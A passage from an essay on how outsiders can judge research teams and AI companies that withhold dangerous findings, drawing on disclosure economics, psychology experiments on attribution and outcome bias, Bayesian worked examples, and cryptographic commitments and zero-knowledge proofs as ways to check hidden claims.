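apples. This comes to 9 apples if 1 percent of sellers cannot disclose and 41 if half cannot. Even a few sellers who are unable to speak therefore make it wrong to assume the worst. Buyers also misjudge both groups. In the first example they undervalue the sellers who cannot speak, whose boxes hold 50 apples on average, and overvalue those who are hiding poor boxes.

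Dangerous research complicates this inference because a team's evidence may be too strong to show safely. The best proof that an attack on a program works is often the attack itself, whereas a team with a vague worry could publish everything it has without helping an attacker. Suppose that teams want outsiders to believe their warnings, that their evidence ranges evenly in strength from 0 to 100, and that those above 90 cannot safely show it. By the same calculation, teams below about 35 will also stay silent, and those in between will disclose. About 22 percent of the silent teams then have the strongest evidence, and the rest have weak evidence. The average for silent teams is about 35, but few of them have evidence near that strength.

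A company may also hide good news to protect its profits. In *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, Dye analysed information whose release would reduce a firm's cash flow. An AI company with an unusually efficient training method has such information, so its silence about the method is no sign that it is poor.

Grossman's argument still applies to anything a team could have disclosed safely. A team that cannot publish an attack can usually say when it will reconsider that decision and whether anyone outside the organisation has examined the evidence. The danger of the attack does not explain a refusal to disclose even this much.

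### How people respond to silence

Real observers don't necessarily reason like Grossman's buyers. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*. A sender learned a secret number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a receiver or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate.

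In theory, senders should reveal every number except 1, which they have no reason to show or hide. In practice, they showed the favourable numbers and withheld the unfavourable ones. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence. If senders hide every 1 and 2, for example, the right guess after silence is 1.5, but a receiver who learns nothing from the silence will guess 3. The senders' expectations about the receivers were accurate on average, so those who stayed silent generally had good reason to expect to benefit.

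Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when people did not get repeated feedback. People who judge researchers rarely get such feedback. They may wait years to learn what a laboratory withheld, if they learn it at all, so they have little chance to correct their habits.

Other experiments found that people judge silence harshly. *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (John, Barasz and Norton, 2016) reports seven experiments on people who withhold personal information. *On job applications and dating websites, it's better to reveal* (Los Angeles Times, 2016) describes the first, in which 126 participants chose between two possible dates. One admitted to "frequently" doing unpleasant things, such as failing to tell a partner about a sexually transmitted disease, while the other had ticked "Choose not to answer" for those questions. Sixty-four percent preferred the first,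 although the second could be no worse.

In a hiring experiment, one candidate reported that their lowest exam grade was an F and the other declined to answer. Participants chose the candidate with the F 89 percent of the time. The Los Angeles Times reported that participants guessed the silent candidate had the higher grade, while PBS reported that they thought both had probably failed but found the refusal less trustworthy. Either way, the silent candidate's expected grade cannot explain the result, because even an employer who assumed that candidate had an F would treat the two as equal.

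Two follow-up experiments added a third kind of person, whose answers were missing because of a supposed computer glitch. Participants were still least interested in the person who had chosen not to answer, so they were reacting to the choice and not only to the missing information. People who withheld information also failed to foresee this reaction. When participants imagined that they sometimes smoked marijuana and that an employer asked about drugs, 70 percent chose not to answer, but participants playing employers preferred candidates who admitted using drugs.

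The two sets of experiments are compatible because Jin and colleagues measured what receivers believed about a hidden number, while John and colleagues measured what people thought of someone who refused to answer. An observer of a silent laboratory could make both mistakes, underestimating how bad its test results were and overestimating how dishonest its staff are.

Much of this does not carry over to research. The candidates and dates were hiding embarrassing facts about themselves, whereas a researcher may be withholding something that would hurt other people. They also gave no reason for their silence and could have answered without endangering anybody. The glitch experiments did not test silence that comes from a duty to others either. A participant who knew that the missing answer would reveal someone else's medical history might have admired the refusal.

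John also told the Los Angeles Times that the findings concern direct questions, where people expect an answer. A computer security researcher who keeps a flaw private for 90 days follows a familiar custom, so colleagues have less reason to take offence. A promise to answer later might also soften a refusal. Discover magazine noted that the dating site Match.com displays "I'll tell you later!" when a user skips a question. A laboratory that announces a date for reconsidering its decision makes a similar promise, although the experiments do not show how much that would help.

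### A worked example with invented numbers

The silence that outsiders judge is usually partial. For example, a company may announce that it has built an AI system, warn that the system is dangerous and refuse to release it. An observer considers three explanations. The company may be withholding the system because it is dangerous. The system may be ordinary, and the company may be exaggerating the danger to gain attention or customers (the publicity explanation). Or the system may be ordinary, and the company may be withholding it because it costs too much to run or contains trade secrets.

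The observer first estimates how likely each explanation was before the announcement, and then how likely a company would be, under each explanation, to warn the public and refuse to release the system. A company that is afraid of its system might withhold it without saying anything, so the second probability is well below 100 percent even if fear is the true explanation. A company worried only about cost has little reason to talk about danger.

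| Explanation | Starting chance | Chance of a warning plus withholding | Chance after the warning | Chance of passing an outside test | Chance after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, and withheld for that reason | 30% | 0.6 | 58% | 0.9 | 84% |
| Ordinary, and announced for publicity | 30% | 0.3 | 29% | 0.2 | 9% |
| Ordinary, and withheld for cost or trade secrecy | 40% | 0.1 | 13% | 0.3 | 6% |

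The observer updates the starting chances with Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Multiplying each explanation's starting chance by the chance of both a warning and withholding under that explanation gives 0.18, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.31. The first explanation's updated chance is 0.18 divided by 0.31, or 58 percent.

An outside laboratory then tests whether the system can do what the company fears. The system passes, which suggests that it can, though the test is imperfect and ordinary systems sometimes pass too. Repeating the calculation with this result raises the probability of the first explanation from 58 to 84 percent. If the system had failed, the probability would have fallen to 15 percent.

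A second observer, who has seen several companies exaggerate, starts with chances of 5, 55 and 40 percent but agrees with the first about everything else. This observer gives the first explanation a 13 percent chance after the warning and 37.5 percent after the test. On the same evidence, one observer is fairly confident that the company is sincere and the other still thinks it probably isn't, though neither has made an error in reasoning. To settle the matter, they can argue about the companies' past conduct, the source of their starting figures, or look for more evidence. If the system also passed a second test, equally reliable and with independent errors, their estimates for the first explanation would rise to 95 and 70 percent.

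Observers may also disagree about what the warning means. Suppose the first observer decides that a company seeking publicity is as likely to issue such a warning as a frightened one, and raises the 0.3 to 0.6. The warning then lifts the probability of the first explanation from 30 percent to only 45 percent. This increase comes entirely from cost and trade secrecy becoming less likely, since the warning no longer helps distinguish fear from publicity.

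The example simplifies motives. A company can fear its system, find it expensive to run and enjoy the attention all at once. The table also leaves out a fourth possibility, that the system is dangerous but the company withholds it mainly because of the cost. Such a system would be just as likely to pass the outside test as the one in the first row. The test is therefore good evidence about the danger but much weaker evidence about the motive, and an observer who considers this fourth possibility should be less than 84 percent sure that danger was the reason.

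### The decisions nobody sees

Grossman's buyers can see that a box has no label, but when a team finds something dangerous and withholds it without saying so, outsiders don't know there is anything to ask about. They mostly learn of cases that the team announced or somebody leaked.

Ellsberg, a US defence analyst before the Pentagon Papers leak, thought people greatly underestimate how much stays hidden. In a passage from his memoir quoted in Daily Kos' *The Cult of Secrecy in Government and the Undermining of Democracy*, he wrote that the great majority of government secrets never leak to the American public, and that officials can keep important ones for decades even when thousands of insiders know them. AI companies may find secrets harder to keep, since their employees can move to rivals and don't usually face the penalties for leaking state secrets.

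Observers who see only the announced cases can misjudge why teams withhold dangerous results. Suppose that 100 teams withhold such results, and 10 of them mainly want publicity. All 10 announce their decision. Only 10 of the other 90 do, perhaps to warn people who need to prepare. The public sees 20 teams, half of which wanted publicity, and may conclude that half of all teams that withhold results do so mainly for publicity, when the true share is one in ten.

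The bias can also work in researchers' favour. A company that buries a result because it makes a product look bad is unlikely to say so, so the public sees too few of the worst decisions as well as too few of the most modest ones. Harm that follows publication is also easier to notice than the effects of secrecy, especially if the attackers reuse published code. When secrecy prevents an attack, there is no event to report, and people who suffer because secrecy delayed a useful defence may never learn that the defence existed.

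Some people are also more likely than others to stay silent. *Information-Optional Policies and the Gender Concealment Gap* (Exley, Fisman and colleagues, 2024) analysed data from two universities that let students replace a letter grade on their transcript with the word "credit". Women were less likely than men to conceal grades, particularly grades that would lower their average, and men gained nearly 50 percent more from the policy. An employer who compared the averages would therefore partly be comparing students' willingness to hide bad grades.

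Comparing AI companies by their published failures can mislead observers, because the company with the longest list may simply be the most candid. An observer can learn more by comparing a company with its own past. Omitting a safety test for the latest system is suspicious if the company published that test for every earlier one, but reveals little if the company has never published such tests.

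### "You would agree if you knew what I know"

A team that cannot show its evidence may tell critics that they would agree if they could see it. This is sometimes true, but a bluffing team can say the same thing. If honest and bluffing teams are equally likely to say it, the statement should not change an observer's mind.

Deference makes most sense when people disagree about a fact that the hidden evidence would settle, such as whether an attack works, and less sense when they disagree about values. Someone who thinks a private company should not decide alone who gets a powerful technology could still think so after reading every secret test result.

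The statement also implies that everyone who has seen the evidence agrees. In the Daily Kos interview, Ellsberg said that presidents work hard to hide opposition to their decisions from people with the same information. When that opposition leaks, officials can no longer dismiss critics as uninformed. An observer should therefore ask whether anyone who has seen the evidence had no stake in the decision and was free to object. If several teams hold the same secret, the unilateralist's curse is another reason not to rely on the most confident team.

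Ellsberg regarded the Pentagon Papers as a test of whether secret evidence justified the Vietnam War. He released more than 4,000 pages, withholding material on negotiations but cutting nothing else, so that nobody could accuse him of removing the good reasons for the war. By his account, readers looked for a convincing case for the war and did not find one. This is an example of insiders whose secrets did not support their position, but it is a single case, and Ellsberg was not a neutral judge of it.

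Even Ellsberg supported the law against leaking classified information on nuclear weapon design, and he thought officials had been wrong to reveal that the United States was listening to Osama bin Laden's phone. Dangerous technical research is more like a weapon design than a memo arguing for war. A laboratory can often keep the technical details secret and still publish its reasons for withholding them, and outsiders have much less cause to take the reasons on trust than the details.

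Outsiders can also consider what the team stands to lose if it is wrong. Grossman discussed sellers whose claims nobody can check directly. Buyers cannot easily judge how well a car is built, but they can see whether it breaks down, so the manufacturer can offer a warranty against breakdowns. A laboratory does something comparable when it commits to a specific prediction that others can later check. A record of accurate warnings helps for the same reason. Outsiders can also check some claims immediately, without learning the secret.

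Another weakness of deference is that insiders can lose the ability to learn from anyone else. Daniel Ellsberg warned Henry Kissinger about this in late 1968, when Kissinger was about to join the government and receive perhaps fifteen or twenty clearances above top secret. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reprints the account from Ellsberg's memoir. Ellsberg said Kissinger would first feel exhilarated, then foolish for having written about these subjects for years without the secret information. After about two weeks he would get used to having it and start to think that everyone without it was a fool. It would take him two or three years to realise how often the information was incomplete or wrong.

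Ellsberg warned Kissinger that, in the meantime, he would find it hard to take advice from experts without clearances. Whenever one spoke, he would wonder, "What would this man be telling me if he knew what I know?" Ellsberg said officials find this question so tiring to answer that they eventually stop listening. They also have to mislead the expert about what they know, so they begin to see the conversation as a way to manage the expert's beliefs. Ellsberg told Kissinger he could become "something like a moron", unable to learn from people with far more experience than he had.

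This is only Ellsberg's recollection, although he said he had seen the effect in his superiors, his colleagues and himself. Secrecy can also isolate people. Slepian, Anicich and Halevy (2024) point out that employees who must keep an organisation's secrets are less able to talk about themselves and their work, which is one of the main ways people form connections. An AI researcher in this position may have fewer casual conversations with outsiders who could correct a mistake.

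Outsiders who do not know the secret often have information that researchers need to decide when to publish. A researcher who knows how to exploit a flaw in a program may need a hospital technician to explain which machines run it and why the hospital cannot switch them off for an update. The researcher can ask several hospitals how long they need to install urgent updates on different kinds of equipment, without revealing which program is affected.

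## Why observers assume recklessness or malice

Outsiders who cannot see a team's evidence often infer its motives from its actions, which is called motive attribution. These inferences can be accurate, but psychologists have found several habits that make them too harsh.

Their experiments mostly concern essay writers, surgeons, company chairmen and political parties. There seems to be no published experiment in which people judge the same laboratory after it publishes a dangerous result and after it withholds one, so applying these findings to researchers is an extrapolation. Surveys of trust in AI companies do not fill this gap. In 2025 the Pew Research Center reported that more than half of US adults, and more than half of the AI experts it surveyed, had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. This suggests that many people are suspicious before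 a company decides anything, but it does not show whether publishing or withholding makes them more suspicious.

### Character and circumstance

People tend to explain an act by the actor's character or beliefs even when they know that circumstances forced it. Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University a short exam essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba and asked them to estimate the writer's real opinion. Some students learned that the writer could take either side, while others learned that the exam question had specified which side to take, for or against Castro.

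The students estimated each writer's attitude on a scale from 10, strongly against Castro, to 70, strongly in favour. When writers had chosen their side, the estimates were 59.6 for a favourable essay and 17.4 for a critical one. When the instructor had assigned the side, the estimates still differed, at 44.1 and 22.9. Knowing that the side was assigned only halved the gap, from about 42 points to 21, although an assigned essay reveals very little about what its writer thinks.

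Jones and Harris worried that some students had missed the instructions or had not believed them. They ran a second experiment in which they presented the essay as a speech for a college debate, where speakers often defend positions they do not hold. Students again read the speech as a sign of the speaker's opinion. When speakers who had been assigned a side gave a balanced speech, students concluded that they opposed that side.

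The main result has held up very well. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated a later version of the experiment, about the death penalty, with 7,197 people in many countries. Participants rated how strongly the writers of assigned essays supported the death penalty, on a scale from 1 to 15. The average rating was 11.0 for writers who had argued for it and 4.5 for those who had argued against it. These averages were 1.82 standard deviations apart (*d* = 1.82), and psychologists usually call a difference of 0.8 large. The effect appeared in every sample and was about the same size in Western and less Western countries.

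Some of this may be sensible, since a person who believes in a cause can probably argue for it better. Klein and colleagues found a larger effect when participants thought the essay was more persuasive. But the effect seems too large for that to explain all of it.

Researchers also act under constraints. A funder may insist on publication, or a lawyer may advise against it. Niels Ferguson withheld the flaw in Intel's HDCP system because he feared prosecution. The experiments suggest that observers who know about a constraint will allow for it, but not enough, and those who have never heard of it can't allow for it at all. The balanced speeches also suggest that if the law requires a company to publish a safety report and the report is lukewarm, readers may conclude that the company opposes the law, when its staff may simply have had mixed results.

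A 2006 analysis of 173 published studies by the psychologist Bertram Malle found little support for the general claim that people explain their own acts by circumstances and other people's by character. The average difference was close to zero. The expected pattern appeared for negative events but reversed for positive ones, so it may still hold after a release has gone badly. Researchers might then blame competition for a rushed paper, while their critics blame greed. Malle's result does not count against Jones and Harris, who studied only how people judge others.

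### Foreseeing harm and intending it

Most teams that publish something dangerous can foresee that somebody may misuse it. People sometimes confuse foreseeing the misuse with wanting it.

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman. In one version of the story, the chairman hears that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment, says he does not care at all about harming the environment, and starts the programme. Of the people who read this version, 82 percent said he harmed the environment intentionally. The others read the same story with "help" in place of "harm". The chairman again knew what would happen and did not care, but only 23 percent said he helped the environment intentionally.

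Knobe got a similar result from 42 people who read about a lieutenant whose order moves soldiers either into or out of the line of fire. Across the two experiments, people gave characters who caused harm an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame, and those who helped 1.4 out of 6 for praise. Klein and colleagues repeated the chairman experiment with 7,982 people and found a larger difference (*d* = 1.75, compared with Knobe's 1.45).

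Researchers disagree about what the result means. Adams and Steadman, to whom Knobe later replied, accepted that people talk this way but doubted that the wording reveals how people understand intention. A person who says "he did it intentionally" may mean only that the chairman deserves blame. The distinction matters less in a public argument, because newspaper readers who read that a laboratory "knowingly armed criminals" may well take it as a claim about what the laboratory wanted.

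If people judge researchers as they judged Knobe's chairman, a team will get a lot of blame when criminals use its paper and little praise when defenders do. Candour could add to the blame, because a careful section on possible misuse proves that the team foresaw it, while a team that never considered misuse can say it was surprised. Observers who punish the candid team more are discouraging the kind of forethought that Partnership on AI recommends. Still, few researchers announce that they do not care about the harm, as the chairman does, and observers may judge a team less harshly if it can point to what it did to reduce the danger.

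Withholding a result can also lead to foreseeable harm, for example when users keep running a program because nobody has told them of a flaw. People are generally more lenient about harm caused by inaction. *Omission bias*, a replication with 313 participants, found that people rated harm caused by acting as more immoral than harm caused by failing to act. This should make observers harsher towards researchers who publish than towards those who stay silent. Observers may be less lenient towards a team that publicly refuses to release a result, since a refusal looks more like an act than silence does.

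### Judging the decision by what happened next

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that stops him from working. An operation would relieve the pain and add about five years to his life, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His doctor decides to go ahead. Students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when they read that the operation succeeded and −0.05 when they read that it failed.

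The students knew the odds, so the patient's outcome gave them no further information about how good the decision was. Across all the matched cases, they still rated decisions 0.7 points higher after a success than after a failure. But in 46 percent of the pairs, the student gave both decisions the same rating, sometimes because they remembered their earlier answer.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) avoided that problem in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* by showing each of 692 participants only one version of the heart case. The effect was large (*d* between 0.77 and 1.1, depending on whether the doctor or the patient made the decision). Even participants who said that outcomes should not count rated the decision lower after a failure (*d* = 0.64, though this estimate is much less precise). So an observer who sincerely believes in judging researchers by what they knew at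 the time may still be swayed by the result.

Suppose two teams publish similar attack methods after equally careful reviews. Criminals use the first team's method to attack hospitals, and nobody misuses the second team's. Observers will probably call the first team reckless and forget about the second. If a team instead holds back a system and no disaster follows, its warning looks exaggerated, even if holding the system back prevented the disaster. Baron and Hershey found, in experiments with money, that people thought less of a choice when the rejected option turned out well. A team that withholds a result would therefore look worse if a rival published the same thing and no harm followed.

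Hindsight may also change how observers estimate risk. Participants in the medical experiments knew that the risk of death was 8 percent, but people who judge real decisions have to estimate the risk themselves, often after they know what happened. Fischhoff (1975) gave people a passage about a historical or clinical event and asked how likely each of four outcomes was. Some read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the true one, though for three of these groups the sentence was false. People who were told an outcome, whether true or false, tended to rate it as more likely than people who weren't told, and they expected people without that knowledge to have seen it the same way.

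The evidence for this bias is broad, but the effect is smaller and less reliable than the others. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17 (a *d* of roughly 0.35). *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) found an average effect of 0.39 across 95 studies. Replications of the original experiments have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's online record of replications, lists one success with 890 people and a *d* of 0.60, and two failures.

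One of the failures is a Brazilian study of 431 people by Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*. It found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not (*d* = 0.12). The other, from 2024, had a very similar design and reported its result in almost the same words, so the two may not be independent. The evidence overall suggests that hindsight distorts judgement on average, but not necessarily every observer's judgement of every case.

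Hindsight bias matters in court because a judge may have to decide whether a defendant could have foreseen the harm. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports that the overwhelming majority of studies on negligence have found a hindsight effect. In October 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for manslaughter. They had met to assess the risk of an earthquake in L'Aquila six days before one killed about 300 people there. Many scientists saw the verdict as punishment for failing to predict an unpredictable earthquake. Prosecutors said the group had wrongly reassured residents, a complaint about its conduct before the earthquake that doesn't depend on hindsight. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in 2014.

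To someone judging a research team after an attack, the danger of publishing seems obvious, and after a year without one, it seems obvious that secrecy was unnecessary. Observers can partly guard against this bias by looking for estimates that people made before the outcome, such as a reviewer's dated comments or news reports from the week of the decision.

### Good deeds that pay, and opponents who do them

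Researchers who protect the public often benefit too. A laboratory that warns of a danger may gain readers, funding or customers, and benefiting from the warning can damage its reputation more than plain self-interest would.

In one of the four experiments in *Tainted Altruism* (2014), George Newman and Daylian Cain described a man who offers to help at a woman's workplace to win her affection. Participants judged him less moral if she worked in a homeless shelter than if she worked in a coffee shop, although they recognised that helping at the shelter did more good. Newman and Cain argue that people compare a good deed done for a selfish motive with the same deed done selflessly, but don't compare a merely selfish act with a generous alternative. Participants judged self-interested good deeds less harshly when reminded that the actor could have done no good at all.

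By the same reasoning, a company that withholds a hacking tool, warns the public and gains customers from the attention may look worse than one that sells an ordinary product for profit. Once observers notice the benefit, they will find it convincing that the company gave the warning for publicity. But the benefit alone does not show that the warning was false, or that the company would have stayed silent without the benefit.

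People are also less generous towards opponents. Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges (2014) asked 661 American Democrats and Republicans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians why each side took part in their conflict. People said their own side acted more from love of its members than from hatred of the other side, but that the other side acted more from hatred. The bias shrank in a further experiment, when the researchers offered Americans money for accurate answers about the opposing party. So at least part of the bias came from carelessness or loyalty, which people could correct when they had a reason to.

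Klein and colleagues retested 28 effects, and 13 failed to replicate. Neither of these findings was among the 28, so both deserve more caution than the results on assigned essays and side effects. Disputes about publishing research are also much milder than the conflict between Israelis and Palestinians, but a similar pattern is plausible. Someone who favours openness may think that companies withhold their models because they want power, and that open developers release theirs because they care about access. Someone who favours caution may think that open developers want fame, and that companies withhold models because they care about safety. Rival companies also have commercial reasons to think badly of each other.

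### When either choice looks like bad faith

A university laboratory, partly funded by an AI company, might find a cheap way to strip the safety controls from downloadable AI models. If it publishes the method, critics can point out that it foresaw the misuse, that a well-known conference accepted the paper and that the head of the laboratory was promoted soon afterwards. The danger will seem obvious in hindsight if someone then misuses the method. If the laboratory withholds the method instead, critics can say that it is protecting its sponsor, that it won't let anyone check its claim and that the secrecy made it famous. They may also think its fears were exaggerated if no harm follows.

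An accusation of recklessness or malice could be true. But an observer who would become more suspicious of a laboratory whether it published or withheld its research is reasoning incorrectly, because publishing and withholding cannot both be evidence of bad faith.

Suppose an observer starts with a 30 percent suspicion that a laboratory is acting in bad faith. The observer thinks that 80 percent of laboratories acting in bad faith would publish, compared with 50 percent of honest ones. By Bayes' rule, publication should raise the suspicion to 41 percent, and withholding should lower it to 15 percent. If the observer thinks that both kinds of laboratory are equally likely to publish, neither choice should change the suspicion.

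The way a laboratory publishes or withholds research can also raise suspicion. It might publish without telling anyone who could fix the problem, or withhold the method from the public while selling it to a customer. Such behavior is evidence because honest laboratories would be less likely to do it. An observer can test an accusation by asking, before the laboratory decides, what an honest laboratory would do. If no choice would have satisfied the observer, the accusation rests on the observer's existing opinion of the laboratory.

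### When suspicion is reasonable

This is no reason for observers to presume good faith. Jones and Harris found that people read too much into essays whose authors had no choice, but an essay was good evidence of its author's views when the author could choose. Large companies usually have a choice. A company that complains that its competitors force it to release quickly has also chosen to compete, and it may have helped create the pressure.

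Visible incentives are also evidence. A company that profits from secrecy has a reason to withhold a result whether or not the result is dangerous, so its claims of danger deserve less weight, even if its staff are no greedier than other people. Rules that make scientists declare who funded their work rest on the same reasoning. Readers who believe the *Financial Times* report about Google DeepMind's blocked papers have good reason to ask whether a missing comparison would have been unflattering to the company.

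Observers should give more weight to a company's record than to its incentives, because rivals in the same market have similar incentives but do not all behave alike. If outsiders have checked four of a company's warnings and found three exaggerated, observers should doubt the fifth. They should also give credit for accurate warnings, including those from a company they dislike.

Even results can be fair evidence. Although Baron and Hershey gave their participants everything the doctor knew, they accepted that outcomes can reveal something about a decision when the decision-maker knew things that the judge does not. They thought this especially true when decision-makers have a motive to deceive the people evaluating them. Outsiders who judge dangerous research are often in this position.

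Suppose that half of all teams are careful and half are careless, and that 5 percent of releases by careful teams lead to harm, compared with 20 percent of releases by careless ones. An observer who knows nothing else about a team should think it 80 percent likely to be careless after a harmful release, and 46 percent likely after a harmless one. But if the observer has read the team's records and knows it was careful, the outcome should not change that judgment. Letting it do so is outcome bias. The outcome should matter less to observers who can see more of how a team made its decision.

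Baron and Hershey add that it can make sense to punish people more severely when the consequences are worse, because it is hard to find out what they knew and a clear rule sets a precedent for others. This reasoning can support a legal penalty or a change in policy even when a team meant well, but it does not make an accident malicious.

### Hanlon's razor

Hanlon's razor, a popular rule for resisting suspicion, warns people not to assume malice where stupidity would explain the act. It is usually credited to Robert Hanlon, who contributed it to a 1980 book of jokes about things going wrong. The rule is useful because harmful mistakes are common and few people set out to do harm for its own sake. It also counters the habit Knobe described, because it makes observers look for an explanation in which nobody wanted the harm.

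Hanlon's razor is a poor guide to blame, however, because it offers only malice and stupidity as explanations, and many bad decisions involve neither. An intelligent team may know that a release is dangerous and take the risk to beat a rival. A company may exaggerate a danger to attract investors without wishing anybody harm. If observers rule out malice in these cases and then treat the decision as a simple mistake, they excuse conduct that deserves criticism.

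It also works badly on repeated mistakes. Suppose a company's honest errors are independent and equally likely to help or hurt its business. The chance that five in a row help it is 1 in 32. A run like that suggests another explanation, though not necessarily deliberate deception. Staff may check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones, or outsiders may have heard about only some of the errors. Sincere wishful thinking can still be careless, especially if somebody has already pointed it out.

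Finally, people who know that others will excuse a mistake have a reason to present a deliberate act as a mistake. A company could describe the removal of an unflattering test from a report as an oversight. The razor is therefore best as a starting point for a first offence with little at stake. It should carry less weight when the company had a warning, gained from the error, or will not let anyone examine what happened.

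Using Hanlon's razor to rule out malice can also be unfair to the people being judged. Calling a decision stupid assumes that it was wrong, but a team may have decided well based on facts the critic has not seen.

### Telling the explanations apart

Malice means wanting the harm to happen. Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious risk without a good enough reason. An honest error is a mistake about the facts or the risk, though it may still be negligent if the team skipped checks that a careful team would have made. People can also disagree reasonably because one side has private information or because they weigh the same harms and benefits differently.

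The same act can fit all of these. Suppose a researcher publishes full details of a flaw in hospital software without first telling the vendor, and a week later criminals use the flaw to shut down a hospital.

| Explanation | What the researcher knew or wanted | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Malice | Wanted the vendor's customers to suffer | Messages that express this aim; a release timed to cause the most damage |
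| Recklessness | Knew that hospitals had no fix, but wanted to meet a conference deadline | A colleague's written warning; no attempt to contact the vendor |
| Honest error | Believed that the vendor had already issued a fix | A confusing notice from the vendor; a quick correction afterwards |
| Reasonable decision on unseen facts | Knew that criminals were already using the flaw and that hospitals could switch off the affected feature | Dated reports of earlier attacks, confirmed by someone independent |

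The attack on the hospital is not in the last column because it would have looked much the same in every case. The following questions are about evidence that differs between the explanations.

1. Did the team want the harm, or only something that came with it? A researcher who hoped for fame did not necessarily hope for an attack. Malice becomes more likely if the team chose a more harmful option that gave it no other advantage.

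2. What did the team know before it acted? Dated messages, review notes and warnings from staff are better evidence than anybody's later memory. A written discussion of the risks shows foresight, but the observer should also read what the team decided to do about them.

3. If the team did not know about the danger, would ordinary checks have revealed it? The answer depends on the field's customs at the time. A security researcher who never contacted the vendor has skipped a well-known step, while a machine learning researcher in 2018 may have had no comparable step to follow.

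4. Was there a safer option with most of the same benefits? Leaving out working attack code often costs readers little. If the team considered this and rejected it, its reasons will help to separate recklessness from a reasonable disagreement about how much detail defenders need.

5. What did the team do when it learned of a problem? Someone who has made an honest mistake will usually correct it and help the people affected. A team that hides records or repeats the same mistake is harder to excuse, although lawyers sometimes tell innocent people to stay silent too.

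6. Which unseen fact would make the decision reasonable, and who could confirm it? The researcher in the example might name an earlier attack, and the hospital that suffered it could confirm the date. If the team says only that critics would agree if they knew more, they have nothing to check.

7. Would the observer reach the same verdict if a friend had made the decision, or if it had turned out differently? If not, the observer should return to the records from before the outcome. If those records are missing, it may be possible to say that the decision did harm but not why the team made it.

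## How to check a claim without seeing the secret

A team that withholds a dangerous result can still let outsiders check some of its claims. It can publish a cryptographic commitment, which lets others confirm later that its statement hasn't changed. It can prove a precise fact without revealing the details, show its evidence to a few evaluators, or promise to publish everything on a certain date. Other researchers may also repeat the work. Each method reveals more than the one before, but none shows why the team withheld the result.

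### Cryptographic commitments

A cryptographic commitment is a code that someone publishes while keeping a statement secret. Once they reveal the statement, anyone can use the code to check that it hasn't changed. The code comes from a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of letters and digits. One common hash function, SHA-256, turns "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Anyone can compute the hash of a text, but nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash, or to recover a text from its hash without guessing it.

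Suppose a laboratory finds a flaw in a program on May 1 and wants to be able to prove later that it knew.

1. It writes a statement that names the program and describes the flaw.
2. It joins the statement to a long random string.
3. It publishes the hash of the two together, somewhere with a reliable date.
4. Once the vendor has fixed the flaw, it publishes the statement and the random string. Anyone can hash them and compare the result with the code from May 1.

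The laboratory cannot change the statement in the meantime, because it would need a different text with the same hash. The random string keeps outsiders from guessing the statement early. Without it, someone who suspected a flaw in a web browser could hash "There is a flaw in Firefox", then try other browser names until a hash matched. If the string has 256 random binary digits, they would also have to guess which of 2^256 strings the laboratory used.

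A commitment shows only that somebody had the statement by a certain date. The statement may be false or trivial, and its author may never reveal it. A dishonest team can also commit to many predictions and reveal only the correct ones. For example, it could publish 32 hashes, one for each combination of outcomes of five yes-or-no events, and later reveal only the prediction that came true, so that it seems to have foreseen all five. Observers should ask how many commitments a team has made and whether it has promised to reveal the statements behind all of them.

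A team can publish a hash without saying what it is about. This is useful when the team fears that an announcement would start others searching.

In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that more than 99 percent of them were still unpatched, and that the company published commitments to the undisclosed details and promised to release those details once patches were in place. Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026) reports that the commitments used SHA-3, a newer family of hash functions. Both accounts are second-hand. If they are right, Anthropic can later prove that it had a particular flaw report in April. To confirm the total, it would have to open a commitment for every flaw, and experts would still need to judge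 how serious each one was.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about it. For example, suppose Anna has two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other green. She wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that the balls differ without revealing which is red. Ben holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. He shows them again, and Anna tells him whether he swapped them. She is always right if the balls differ, but has to guess if they are the same colour.

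A cheat has a 1 in 2 chance of passing one round and a 1/2^*k* chance of passing *k* rounds. That is 1 in 1,024 after 10 rounds and about one in a million after 20. Ben becomes almost certain that the balls differ, but he never learns which is red, because Anna only tells him whether he swapped them, which he already knew.

Computer scientists can replace the conversation with a single file that anyone can check. Some software can produce such a file for an ordinary program running on secret data. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds two numbers. The file proves that the program ran correctly and that the sum was 5, but a reader cannot tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

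The claim has to be precise enough for a program to check. A team could prove in this way that it knows an input that crashes a particular piece of software, but not that an AI model is too dangerous to release, because nobody can write a program that decides this.

### Google's hidden quantum circuits

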